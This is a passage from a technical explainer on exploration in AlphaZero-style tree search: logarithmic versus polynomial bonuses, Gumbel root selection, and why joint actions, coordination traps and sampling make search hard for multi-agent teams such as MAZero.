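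Here p is the network's output and η is the noise. A smaller value of the parameter α concentrates the noise on fewer moves. AlphaZero set α to 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, which has the most moves. In the earlier example, a move with a prior of 0.001 needed about 111,000 simulations before its first visit. If η is 0.4 for that move, its prior rises to 0.101 and its first visit comes after about 11 simulations.

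The noise applies only at the root, but every position in a self-play game becomes a root in turn. However, the noise doesn't steer games toward the positions where the network is most uncertain. *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* identifies this as a remaining inefficiency and proposes branching extra games from such positions, using the search's second-ranked moves.

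### Logarithmic and polynomial bonuses

UCT's logarithmic bonus comes from the bandit rule UCB1, whose guarantee concerns *regret*, the total reward lost compared with always playing the best machine. If a machine pays Δ less than the best on average, each play of it costs Δ. In the form given by *On Effective Parallelization of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2020), the expected regret after t plays is at most

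Σ [ (8/Δ + 2Δ) · ln t + Δ ]

where the sum runs over all machines except the best. With one worse machine and Δ = 0.1, the bound after a million plays is about 1,100, whereas always playing the worse machine would lose 100,000. For short runs the bound is useless. Until about 7,100 plays, it is larger than the loss from choosing wrongly every time.

The logarithm is enough for UCB1 because the payouts of one machine are independent, so the chance that their average misses the true mean by a given margin falls exponentially with the number of plays. Results at a node inside a search tree are not independent, because they come from another bandit one level down, which is still exploring and whose choices depend on all its earlier results.

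Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found a gap in Kocsis and Szepesvári's proof that UCT converges. The proof uses a lemma that requires a kind of independence the tree does not have. The proof also assumes that the regret at each node stays close to its mean with exponentially high probability. Earlier work by Audibert and others found that this fails even for an ordinary bandit with fixed payout distributions, where large deviations become rare only at a polynomial rate. Misleading averages are therefore more common than the proof assumes, so the exploration bonus has to be larger to be safe.

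Shah and colleagues replaced the logarithmic bonus √(ln N / N(a)) with one proportional to N^(1/4) / √N(a). With that bonus, they proved that n simulations give a root value with an error of at most

δ · ε₀ + O(1/√n)

where ε₀ is the error of the value estimates at the leaves and δ is a number below 1 that depends on the depth of the tree. The search shrinks the error it starts with and adds a sampling error that falls as the budget grows. Their proof covers deterministic transitions. According to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), later work extended it to random ones, which matters for robots whose wheels sometimes slip.

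Apart from the prior, AlphaGo Zero's bonus is proportional to √N / N(a), the square of Shah's expression. At a node with 10,000 visits, the three bonuses compare as follows without their constants.

| Visits to the action | Logarithmic (UCT) | Shah and colleagues | AlphaGo Zero, without prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.96 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

AlphaGo Zero's form of the bonus favors rarely visited actions most strongly and shrinks fastest as visits accumulate. Shah and colleagues call it qualitatively similar to theirs, but their theorem covers only bonuses in which the visit count has an exponent of at most one half. Their proof therefore supports the general idea of a polynomial bonus but does not extend to PUCT.

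Convergence can also take impractically long. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) analyses a chain of decisions in which the agent can stop or continue at every step. In a chain of length 20, stopping at once earns a reward of 0.95, stopping one step later earns 0.90, and so on down to 0, while continuing to the end earns 1. Stopping sooner looks better in every early sample, so the search must overcome misleading averages at each level before it finds the best path. With equal priors and c at 4, PUCT needs more than 10²⁰⁰ simulations to reach the end for the first time, whereas checking every path in a full binary tree of that depth takes about a million.

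UCT does even worse on the chain. The result is a worst case that assumes the prior and value estimates contain no hint of the reward at the end. A network that recognises the promising states would remove most of the difficulty, but one that has never seen the final reward would not.

### The search as a penalty for leaving the prior

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, give a more direct meaning to c. They showed that the visit shares in AlphaZero's search approximate the policy π that maximises

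Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(P, π), with λ = c · √N / (d + N)

for a node with d actions. The first term is the expected value of acting by π. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P, π) = Σ P(a) · ln( P(a) / π(a) ), which is 0 when π equals the prior and grows as π moves away from it. The constant c therefore sets the price of disagreeing with the network, and the price falls roughly as 1/√N as evidence accumulates. The divergence becomes infinite if π gives no probability to an action with a positive prior, which is why PUCT never completely drops such an action.

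The solution has a simple form:

π(a) = λ · P(a) / (u − Q(a))

The number u makes the probabilities add up to 1. Frankston and Howard point out that u is also the PUCT score that all actions share at the optimum, so the same balance produced the first table. UCT fits the same framework with a different measure of distance from the prior.

Real searches only approximate this policy because visit counts are whole numbers. If the optimal policy stays fixed, each action's share of the visits differs from its optimal probability by at most (d − 1) / (d + N), where d is the number of actions and N is the number of visits. This bound is 1 percentage point for two actions and 100 visits, and 31 points for the 362 moves on an empty Go board and 800 simulations.

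Grill and colleagues changed MuZero to compute the exact policy and use it to choose moves, to search and as the training target. On Ms. Pacman with 5 simulations per move, the changed version learned faster and scored much higher than the original. With about 24 simulations or more, the two performed about equally. Most of the gain came from the better training target at 5 simulations, and from using the exact policy inside the tree at 50, since deep nodes have few visits however large the total budget is.

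On four simulated robot-control tasks, the changed version scored 644 against the unchanged version's 533 at making a two-legged figure run, but the two versions scored within 2% of each other on the other three. Each score is the average of only three training runs with a reduced version of MuZero.

Frankston and Howard used the same formula to speed up the search. Their method allocates simulations according to the prior alone, evaluates all nodes at the same depth together, and then computes the exact policies from the leaves upward. The constant c no longer affects how simulations are allocated and only sets the final penalty. For one Othello position with 1,024 simulations, this took 8.9 milliseconds instead of 390. The search can't shift simulations toward a line that turns out well, but across Connect 4, Dots and Boxes, and Othello, networks trained with it matched those trained with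 the usual search in about a third of the training time.

### Choosing at the root without c

Bandit rules such as UCB1 limit the total loss over all plays, because a gambler loses money on every bad pull. Simulations at the root use only computing time, so only the quality of the action finally chosen matters. The loss from that choice is the *simple regret*. In *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) designed a root procedure around simple regret, with versions called Gumbel AlphaZero and Gumbel MuZero.

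A search that looks only at the most likely actions can do worse than the network's own policy. In one example, three actions have true values of 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling from the network's policy yields 0.2 on average. With two simulations, a search that examines the two most probable actions and plays the better one always gets 0. The search must sometimes examine actions with low priors to find the good ones, without making the policy worse on average.

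The Gumbel procedure has four steps.

1. For each action, draw a random number g(a) from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like distribution with a long right tail, and add it to the logit, the logarithm of the network's probability up to a constant.
2. Keep the m actions with the highest sums. This is equivalent to drawing m different actions at random according to the prior.
3. Divide the simulations among them by *Sequential Halving*: give every remaining action the same number of simulations, drop the worse half, and repeat.
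4. Play the remaining action with the highest g(a) + logit(a) + σ(Q(a)), where σ is an increasing function of the search's value estimate. The halving step ranks actions by the same sum.

Because steps 1 and 4 use the same random numbers, the final action is at least as good as the one the network would have taken, provided the values are correct. The action with the highest g(a) + logit(a) is exactly a random draw from the network's policy. Adding σ(Q) can change that choice only to an action with a higher value, because σ increases with Q. The guarantee holds for every draw of the noise, and therefore on average, with any number of simulations.

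In the three-action case, two draws include the third action with a probability of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2/0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2/0.7, or about 0.49. Once the search evaluates that action, it nearly always plays it. Two simulations, which gave an expected result of 0 before, now raise it from 0.2 to about 0.49. In the earlier choice between two warehouse aisles, three AlphaZero simulations lowered the expected value from 0.54 to 0.50. Two Gumbel simulations examine both aisles and raise the value to almost 0.60, the best possible.

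The authors' choice of σ is

σ(Q) = (c_visit + max N(b)) · c_scale · Q

with c_visit = 50 and c_scale = 1, where max N(b) is the visit count of the most visited action. These two numbers still weigh the search's values against the prior, as c does, and the weight on the values grows with the visits. The practical difference is that Danihelka and colleagues could keep both fixed when they changed the simulation budget.

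*Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge* (2023), a study of chemical process design, gives a Sequential Halving schedule for 200 simulations and 16 sampled actions. Each action gets 3 simulations in the first round, then the best 8 get 6 each, the best 4 get 12 each, and the last 2 get 28 each. *Twice Sequential Monte Carlo for Tree Search* (2025) notes that Sequential Halving has near-optimal guarantees for bandits whose payouts do not change over time. Payouts inside a tree do change, so these guarantees do not fully apply.

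The method computes its training target from action values instead of visit counts, since most actions have no visits. Each tried action gets its value from the search, and each untried action gets the estimated value of the current policy. The target is softmax(logits + σ(Q)), where softmax turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. This raises the probability of actions that did better than average and lowers the probability of those that did worse. Below the root, the basic version still uses PUCT with c. A fuller version replaces PUCT there too, choosing actions so that the visit counts match the improved policy.

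Danihelka and colleagues trained the method on 9×9 Go with 2 to 200 simulations per move and tested the trained networks with 800. It learned much better than MuZero with few simulations, and matched the best existing results on Go, chess and Atari with many. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (Guei, 2023) combined it with a version of MuZero that handles random transitions, and applied the combination to the sliding-tile puzzle 2048. Using 2 to 50 simulations greatly reduced the computation needed for training.

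### Measured effects

Programmers often set c close to 1, at least when value estimates lie between 0 and 1. MuZero starts at 1.25, and goodcoder666's Connect 4 program *katac4* uses 1.1. These similar settings are little evidence of how much a poor choice weakens play. Measuring that requires matches between copies of a program that differ only in c.

Albert Silver, a tester of Leela Chess Zero, ran such a match and posted the result in the forum thread *cPUCT=3.0 is +66 Elo* (2018). Over 254 games, the version with c at 3.0 won 57, drew 169 and lost 28 against the version with c at 1.7, a lead of 40 Elo points with a 95% range of about 15 to 65. Another participant in the thread warned that games between near-identical programs exaggerate differences in strength. The version with the higher c was fairly clearly stronger, but the size of its lead is uncertain, and the result applies to that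 network at that speed.

Changing the form of the exploration bonus can also help. Cazenave automatically generated many small formulas and tested them in Go as replacements for PUCT's exploration term. One formula improved on the standard term at the root, and a different one did so at nodes near the leaves. This fits the argument for simple regret, in which the root serves a different purpose from the rest of the tree.

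The most recent gains come from adjusting the balance separately for each action. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, start from a weakness in Gumbel AlphaZero's σ, which applies one weight to all actions at a node, based on the most visited one. An action with 2 visits then has its estimate trusted as much as one with 60. Their rule instead updates the policy by

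π'(a) ∝ π(a) · exp( Â(a) / η(a) )

where Â(a) is the action's estimated advantage over the policy's average and η(a) grows with the uncertainty of that estimate. In the search, they take the variance of an action's value to be proportional to 1/N(a), so a value from few visits moves the policy less.

After training on 9×9 Go for 34 million frames, with five training runs per version, agents using the new rule led standard Gumbel AlphaZero by 108 Elo points, or about 65% of games won. Oren and colleagues then added a small network output that predicts a separate value for every action, including untried ones. This strengthened the new rule but weakened the old one, widening the gap to 277 points, or about 83% of games won. When all the searches used the same fixed network, the new rule with this extra output played better than every PUCT and Gumbel variant they compared, at every simulation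 budget they tried in both 9×9 Go and chess.

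## Why joint actions overwhelm the search

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that a fully informed team can be treated as a single player, whose move is the joint action, without changing the best achievable value or the set of optimal joint policies. AlphaZero's search could therefore run on a team unchanged, with one branch for each joint action, but the large number of branches is a problem.

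### How fast the count grows

Three robots with five actions each have 5³ = 125 joint actions, and eight agents with ten actions each have 10⁸. On the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) map 27m_vs_30m, 27 marines fight 30 enemies, and each marine can stop, move in one of four directions or shoot at a particular enemy. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Planning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of joint actions there at about 10⁴², compared with about 300 possible moves per turn in Go.

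Published searches for teams use few simulations per decision. MAZero, Liu and colleagues' extension of MuZero to teams, used 100 on SMAC. *NonZero* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also used 100 on SMAC and SMACv2, and 50 on MatGame, a test that scores the team's joint action from a payoff table. The following table shows what share of the root's joint actions 100 simulations could cover if each tried a different one.

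| Team | Agents | Actions per agent | Joint actions | Share tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two warehouse robots | 2 | 5 | 25 | all |
| Three warehouse robots | 3 | 5 | 125 | 80% |
| SMAC map 2c_vs_64zg | 2 | up to 70 | up to 4,900 | 2% |
| Largest MatGame task in *NonZero* | 8 | 10 | 10⁸ | 0.0001% |
| SMAC map 27m_vs_30m | 27 | about 36 | about 10⁴² | 10⁻³⁸% |

These shares cover only the first step. UCT tries every action once first, and even with three robots this would use up 100 simulations before the tree got past its first level. In *Towards Low-Dimensional Search for Mastering Multi-Agent Planning*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the result as a tree so sparse that planning falls back to near-random exploration. Faster hardware helps little, because running ten times as many simulations only makes up for adding one more agent with ten actions.

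The number of agents matters much more than the number of actions each agent has. The two agents on 2c_vs_64zg have up to 4,900 joint actions, about as many as the 4,672 outputs of AlphaZero's chess network. MAZero's advantage over other methods stood out on this map, and Liu and colleagues compare this advantage to MuZero's strength in Go.

Trying a few joint actions at random can be enough when many of them are good, but good ones can become rare as agents are added. Suppose half of each agent's actions are acceptable whatever the others do. Then every agent's action is acceptable in 1 of 8 joint actions for three agents, 1 of 256 for eight and 1 of 134 million for 27. A hundred random tries almost certainly include such a joint action for three agents. The chance is about a third for eight agents and below one in a million for 27.

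### Why a larger exploration constant does not help

With a uniform prior over 10⁸ joint actions, each has P = 10⁻⁸. After 100 visits to the node, the PUCT bonus of an untried joint action is

c · 10⁻⁸ · √100 / (1 + 0) = c · 10⁻⁷

Suppose the first joint action the search tries has a value estimate 0.1 above the default for untried ones. An untried action's score catches up only if the exploration constant c is about a million. If c stayed at MuZero's starting value of 1.25, the search would repeat its first joint action for about 6 × 10¹³ simulations before trying a second.

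Even with the exploration constant c at a million, the search uses about its first 100 simulations on one joint action. To try a new one in every simulation, c has to exceed roughly 20 million. The search then samples 100 joint actions once each, and the chance that the best one is among them is one in a million. The constant multiplies the bonus of every untried action by the same factor, so only the prior can change which of them the search tries first.

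A trained prior is uneven, which creates a different problem. Suppose each of the eight agents gives its favourite action a probability of 0.6 and spreads the remaining 0.4 evenly over its other nine actions. The prior of a joint action is the product of the agents' probabilities. The table assumes that the joint action of all the favourites keeps its lead of 0.1 and c stays at 1.25.

| Agents that leave their favourite | Joint actions of this kind | Prior of each | Simulations before the search tries any of them |
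|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.017 | 0 |
| one | 72 | 0.0012 | about 4,100 |
| two | 2,268 | 0.00009 | about 750,000 |
| three | 40,824 | 0.000007 | about 140 million |

For each additional agent that has to change its action, the joint action's prior falls by a factor of 13.5, and the search takes about 180 times as many simulations to try it. A search with 100 simulations would try only the joint actions with the highest priors. Dirichlet noise at the root would raise the priors of only a few joint actions, chosen at random from 10⁸.

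### What a policy network can express

A network with one output per joint action quickly becomes impossible to build as the number of joint actions grows. For 10⁸ joint actions, a final layer fed by 128 hidden units would need 12.8 billion weights, and each search would provide visit counts for at most 100 of the outputs. For 10⁴² joint actions, no computer could store the layer.

Learning fails at joint-action counts that are still small enough to store. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained a network with one output per joint action on a payoff game for several agents with three actions each. The network did not learn the payoffs in the available training time, while networks that split the output among agents at least ranked the safer actions correctly. Liu and colleagues tested a version of MAZero that treated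 the whole team as one agent, and it learned to win only on the simplest SMAC map. It failed even on 2c_vs_64zg, whose joint actions would fit in a chess-sized output, so the number of joint actions cannot be the whole explanation. The single-agent version also did not share network weights across agents, as MAZero does, and sharing them helped a great deal in the same experiment.

The usual remedy is one small policy per agent, with the joint probability as their product:

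P(a₁, …, aₙ) = p₁(a₁) · p₂(a₂) · … · pₙ(aₙ)

If the joint policy is a product of one policy per agent, eight agents with ten actions each need 80 outputs. MAZero uses this form. However, the product treats the agents' choices as independent, which rules out some useful policies.

Two robots carrying a long shelf, for example, must pass a pillar on the same side. A policy that keeps both options open would choose "both left" half the time and "both right" the other half. The robots cannot follow this policy if they choose independently. If robot 1 goes left with probability p and robot 2 with probability q, the policy requires pq = ½ and (1 − p)(1 − q) = ½. These equations give p + q = 1, but then pq is at most ¼. With p = q = ½, the robots go to different sides half the time.

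*Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* illustrates the same limit with a meal. In its example, the best policy serves milk with cereal 90% of the time and vodka with pickles 10% of the time. Choosing the drink and food independently in those proportions mismatches them in 18% of meals.

*Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) studies a game in which two agents each choose between two actions and receive a reward of 1 only if they choose differently. If both agents follow the same policy, their average reward is at most 0.5. With separate policies they can learn to get a reward of 1, but they settle on one of the two solutions. In a version with four agents and four actions, all four must choose differently, so 24 of the 256 joint actions are solutions. Separately trained policies always settled on a single solution,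 while a policy in which each agent chooses after seeing the earlier agents' choices covered all 24.

Agents that choose in sequence can represent any joint policy, although Fu and colleagues found that this approach trains more slowly, particularly with many agents. Agents can instead use a random signal that all of them see. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) proves that such a signal is enough to reproduce an even mix of the two solutions exactly. For the shelf, the signal could be a coin flip, with the robots agreeing to go left on heads and right on tails.

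Pooling the agents' information does not have the same effect. In *Bridging MARL to SARL* (2026), the agents compute a shared summary of everything they observe, then choose their actions independently. If the summary contains no randomness, the joint policy in any given situation is still a single product of the agents' individual policies.

A product policy can also lose what a search has found. Suppose the search at the pillar finds that the two matched joint actions are equally good and gives each half the visits. A product policy minimizes AlphaZero's policy loss when each robot's probabilities match how often it took each action in the search, which is 50% left and 50% right. The next search therefore starts with a uniform prior over the four joint actions, which puts half its weight on the two mismatched ones.

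A small imbalance resolves the tie. If "both left" gets 60% of the visits, each robot's policy moves to 60% left, and the prior becomes 0.36 for "both left" and 0.16 for "both right". If each later search divides all its visits between these two in proportion to their priors, "both left" gets 69%, then 84%, then 96%. The team then has a convention, which is all it needs to get past the pillar. But if the right side later turns out to be better, the team would have trouble switching, because the prior for "both right" is almost zero and the robots collide if only one of them changes sides.

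### The coordination trap

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced the climbing game, which researchers still use to test teams. Two agents each choose A, B or C, and both receive the payoff in the corresponding cell. Each average is an agent's expected payoff from an action if its partner chooses at random.

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C | Agent 1's average |
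|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 |
| **Agent 1: C** | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |
| **Agent 2's average** | −6.3 | −7.7 | 3.7 | |

In seven of the nine cells, at least one agent can raise the payoff by changing its own action. At (C, C), where the payoff is 5, agent 1 can switch to B to raise it to 6. At (B, C), agent 2 can then switch to B to raise it to 7. *QSIM* (2026) describes (C, C) as a local optimum, which these payoffs do not support.

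The exceptions are (A, A) and (B, B). From (A, A), which pays 11, any change by one agent leads to 0 or −30. From (B, B), which pays 7, agent 1 can reach −30 or 0 and agent 2 can reach −30 or 6, so neither gains by changing alone, although both would gain by switching to A together. *NonZero* calls this situation a *coordination trap*. Both cells are Nash equilibria, joint actions that no player can improve on alone.

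Claus and Boutilier gave the game to two learners that estimated the value of their actions from experience and explored less over time. Both started with C, the only action with a positive average. Once agent 2 was playing C regularly, agent 1 found that B paid more. Agent 2 then switched to B too. They stayed there because by then they seldom explored, and leaving (B, B) would have required both to try A at once.

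*Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the term *relative overgeneralisation* for the first part of this path, in which an action looks good because it is safe with almost any partner. Action A is best only when the partner also plays A, and averaging over the partner's random choices hides this.

Knowing the payoffs isn't enough to solve the problem. Claus and Boutilier also tested learners that estimated the value of every joint action, and they did little better than the others. These learners still rated their own actions by the expected payoff given how the partner had behaved so far. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly finds that agents trained with a value network that sees both agents' actions receive, in expectation, the same policy updates as agents trained with separate value networks.

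Rating each action by its best possible outcome does work here, since A can yield 11. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) repeated the game for 25 rounds per episode. It reports a return of 275 with optimistic updates, or 11 per round, compared with 150 to 175 for other methods, or 6 to 7 per round.

Optimism can fail when there are several best outcomes. Claus and Boutilier's penalty game has payoff rows (10, 0, k), (0, 2, 0) and (k, 0, 10), where k is zero or negative. With k at −10, an optimistic agent rates its first and third actions at 10 each. Two such agents get 10 half the time and −10 the other half, so they average 0, less than the 2 they would get if both chose the safe middle action. In Claus and Boutilier's experiment, both agents reached an optimal outcome when they also weighed how likely the partner was to choose the matching action.

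Traps also occur outside payoff tables. *When Should Agents Coordinate in Differentiable Sequential Decision Problems?* (2026) describes them in motion planning, where each vehicle's path can be the best response to the others' paths while the group as a whole moves badly. Suppose two vehicles choose positions x and y and share the cost function x² + y² − 3xy. At x = y = 0, either vehicle raises the cost by moving alone, but if both move to 1, the cost falls to −1. The cost has positive curvature in each vehicle's own position, so checking those curvatures alone does not reveal the direction in which the vehicles should move together.

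*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example with hidden information. Alice sees whether Bob's lever releases a tiger or a trampoline, then decides whether to jump. Bob sees only her choice before deciding whether to pull the lever. If Alice never jumps and Bob never pulls, neither gains by changing strategy alone. Two widely used learning methods for teams, MAPPO and QMIX, mostly settled on this outcome in earlier experiments. Several language-model agents found the best policy by reasoning about changes to both players' behaviour at once.

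A tree search that gives every joint action its own branch avoids the trap in the climbing game, because nine simulations are enough to try every cell. The trap returns when the table is too large to list and the search has to rely on a prior or change one agent's action at a time. If both agents have learned to play B with probability 0.9 and A with probability 0.05, a product prior gives (B, B) 81% and (A, A) 0.25%. Escaping is harder when more agents have to change their actions together. With eight agents and ten actions each, there are 72 ways to change one agent's action, 2,268 ways to change two and 43 million ways to change all eight. Estimates that add up one number per agent also have difficulty with the climbing game's payoffs.

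It is less clear how often real tasks contain such traps. Liu and colleagues argue that agents in many environments act almost independently most of the time and cooperate closely only in exceptional situations. If so, the size of the joint action space would matter less than it seems for most decisions, and most of the difficulty would come from a few.

### Simultaneous moves against an opponent

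Games between opponents who move at the same time also have a table of joint actions at every node, but good play in them can require choosing at random. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, any fixed choice loses to an opponent who knows it. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (Becker and Sunberg, 2025) extended AlphaZero to two-player zero-sum games with simultaneous moves.

At each node, their search builds a matrix with an entry for every pair of actions:

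Ã(i, j) = A(i, j) + c · P(i, j) · √N / (1 + N(i, j))

A(i, j) is the estimated value if player 1 chooses i and player 2 chooses j. The second term is the PUCT bonus, in which the prior P(i, j) is the product of the two players' policies. The search computes an approximately optimal random strategy for each player and draws the next pair of actions from these strategies. During backup, it solves the matrix again without the bonus and passes the solution's value up the tree instead of an average.

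Becker and Sunberg solve the matrix by *regret matching*, which plays each action in proportion to how much more reward it would have produced so far than the strategy actually used. Solving the matrix exactly by linear programming was slower and often settled on a single action, which is risky while the entries are rough estimates. They also prove that an error in the value estimates at the leaves is multiplied by the discount factor γ at each level. With γ at 0.95 and a depth of ten, at most 60% of the largest leaf error reaches the root.

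Becker and Sunberg tested the method on a chase between two vehicles and on a satellite trying to keep another in view, against opponents computed to exploit each learned strategy as much as possible. More search made the strategies harder to exploit in both tasks. The experiments cover only two players and deterministic transitions, and they list the growing computation needed for larger joint action spaces among the limitations.

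The product prior is less of a limitation for this method than for a team, because two opponents choose independently at an equilibrium anyway. All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same value, so finding any one of them is enough. In a team game, equilibria can have different values, such as 7 and 11 in the climbing game. When regret matching starts from random play and uses the climbing game's exact payoffs, it moves from (C, C) to (B, C) to (B, B) and stays there, as Claus and Boutilier's learners did.

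A fully informed team can always do as well with one fixed joint action as with random play, because the expected payoff of a random policy is a weighted average of the joint actions' payoffs and cannot exceed the largest. That joint action splits into one fixed action per agent, so a central planner only has to find the best joint action and tell each agent its part. Agents that choose separately can still break ties differently, so *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* calls the single-player view exact only for centralised execution. With ten actions per agent, the payoff matrix at a node has 100 entries for two opponents, while the planner for a team of eight has to find the largest of 10⁸.

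## Searching a sample of the joint actions

A planner can avoid listing 10⁸ joint actions by drawing a few at random and searching only those. Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced Sampled MuZero, a version of MuZero that does this, in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021). They designed it for single agents with too many actions to list, such as a simulated human body with 21 joints. If each joint has seven settings, the body has 7²¹, or about 6 × 10¹⁷, actions. A team of 21 agents with seven actions each has the same number of joint actions, so the method carries over directly.

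### Drawing actions and correcting the prior

When Sampled MuZero adds a node to the tree, it draws K actions, with replacement, from a *proposal distribution* β. The search can choose only among these actions at that node. Let β̂(a) be the share of the K draws that produced action a. In the PUCT formula, the search replaces the prior P(a) with a corrected prior proportional to

( β̂(a) / β(a) ) · P(a)

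Suppose two robots must pass a pillar and the search draws four samples from a uniform proposal.

| Joint action | Prior P | Proposal β | Draws | β̂ | (β̂/β) · P | Corrected prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both left | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| both right | 0.3 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| left, right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| right, left | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

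"Both right" was drawn twice when one draw was expected, so its weight doubles. "Right, left" was never drawn, so this search excludes it. Averaged over many samples, the weight (β̂/β) · P of each action equals its original prior. The rest of MuZero stays the same, including using visit counts as the training target.

Without the correction, the network's preferences can count twice, once in the sampling and again in the search. Suppose actions A and B are equally good, with priors of 0.9 and 0.1, and the search draws two samples from the prior. It draws A twice in 81% of cases and one of each in 18%. With the original priors, A gets about 90% of the visits when both are sampled, so its average share is 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.9 = 0.97. The network learns this figure, and the next round raises it to 0.998, although A is no better than B. With the corrected prior, A and B get equal visits when both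 are sampled, so A's average share stays at 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

Hubert and colleagues recommend using the network's policy P as the proposal β, so that the few samples go to plausible actions. P and β then cancel, and the corrected prior is β̂. Unless the policy is concentrated, draws from a large joint action space seldom repeat, so each sampled joint action gets a prior of about 1/K. The policy then affects which joint actions are sampled but does little to rank them afterwards.

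Searching only K sampled joint actions solves the problem of tiny priors. In the earlier example with a uniform prior over 10⁸ joint actions, the search repeated its first choice for 6 × 10¹³ simulations because that choice was ahead by 0.1 in value. With K = 10 and the same exploration constant of 1.25, the search tries a second joint action in its third simulation.

Hubert and colleagues tested the correction on the task of making the simulated human run, using 5 and 20 samples. The corrected prior worked much better than the original when there were few samples. The gap narrowed when the search evaluated every sampled action at the root once before starting, because the value estimates then mattered more than the prior. They rejected the alternative of searching with the original prior and correcting the visit counts afterwards, because it divides coarse visit counts by probabilities that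 can be very small, which can make training unstable.

Sampled MuZero needed only a small number of sampled actions, K, in all three tests that varied K. In Go, which has 362 moves, it came close to the strength of MuZero searching every move when K was 50. In Ms. Pacman, two samples were too few, but three nearly matched the full search over 18 actions. In the task of making a simulated human run, Sampled MuZero learned a good policy with three samples and gained nothing from more than ten. The Go and Ms. Pacman results come from one training run per setting, and the running results come from six.

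### The odds of missing a joint action

Small samples probably work for the human body because many of its 6 × 10¹⁷ actions are nearly as good as the best one. A small sample can easily include a stride slightly better than usual, and training can gradually move toward it. When a team succeeds only with one exact combination of actions, there are no slightly better combinations for training to move toward.

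Suppose only one joint action works, and each of n agents assigns probability p to its own part of it. One draw from the product of their policies finds that joint action with probability pⁿ, and K draws all miss it with probability (1 − pⁿ)^K. The table shows this probability for K = 7.

| Agents | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64% | 15% | 0.06% |
| 8 | 97% | 66% | 2% |
| 27 | almost 100% | 99.95% | 66% |

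Suppose each agent in a team of eight independently samples its right action with probability p. To have a 95% chance of including the right joint action, the team would need about 6 samples at p = 0.9, 51 at p = 0.7 and 766 at p = 0.5. The last number exceeds MAZero's budget of 100 simulations. Sampling therefore works well only after the agents have nearly learned what to do.

Hubert and colleagues' Sampled MuZero can draw actions from a broader proposal, β ∝ P^(1/τ), where a temperature τ above 1 spreads the draws over more actions. This can make the search worse for a team. Suppose an agent gives its best action a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest evenly among nine others. At τ = 2, the best action's probability drops to 0.5. If all eight agents do this, the chance of missing the right joint action with seven samples rises from 2% to 97%. The extra variety helps when the agents'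 favourite actions are wrong, but it hurts the search when most of them are right.

Each node in the tree draws its own sample, so the chance that the tree contains a whole plan shrinks as the plan gets longer. At p = 0.5, a plan that needs the right joint action three times in a row appears in the tree in about one of every 50,000 searches.

Hubert and colleagues proved that the training target from a sampled search converges to the target from a full search as K grows. Their result also approximates the variance of a joint action's share of the target. If a full search would give all its visits to a joint action with proposal probability 1/256, the approximate variance is 255/K. Since a share must lie between 0 and 1, the approximation is useful only when K is well above 255.

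Repeating the search from similar positions helps somewhat. At p = 0.5, the chance that at least one of 100 such searches includes the right joint action is 94%. Finding it once can raise its probability, but that training example competes with many from searches that missed it. Repetition is almost no help in a coordination trap. If all eight agents have learned the second-best solution and each gives its part of the best one a probability of 0.05, a single draw finds the best one with probability 4 × 10⁻¹¹.

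### MAZero's model

Liu and colleagues built MAZero on Sampled MuZero. It samples 10 joint actions per node and runs 100 simulations per decision. Its learned model has one set of networks that every agent uses for itself and another that combines information from the whole team.

- The *representation network* turns an agent's last four observations into a hidden state of 128 numbers.
- The *communication network* takes all agents' hidden states and actions and returns a vector for each agent with information about the others. It uses attention, which computes for each agent a weighted mix of what the others contribute.
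- The *dynamics network* predicts an agent's next hidden state from its current one, its own action and its communication vector.
- The *policy network* turns an agent's hidden state into probabilities for its own actions.
- The *reward network* and *value network* each read all the hidden states together and return one number for the team. The reward network also reads the joint action.

All agents share the same representation, dynamics and policy weights, so these networks do not grow with the team, and one agent's experience also trains the model the others use. Sharing suits SMAC, where similar units often behave alike, for example by shooting at the same enemy.

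The communication network is necessary because agents change each other's situations. Suppose an enemy has 10 health points and each marine's shot removes 6. If one marine fires, whether the enemy survives the step depends on whether a second marine fires at it too. *MA-JEPA* (2026), which presents another learned model for teams, also notes that in SMAC an agent's own action generally cannot determine whether an enemy survives an attack.

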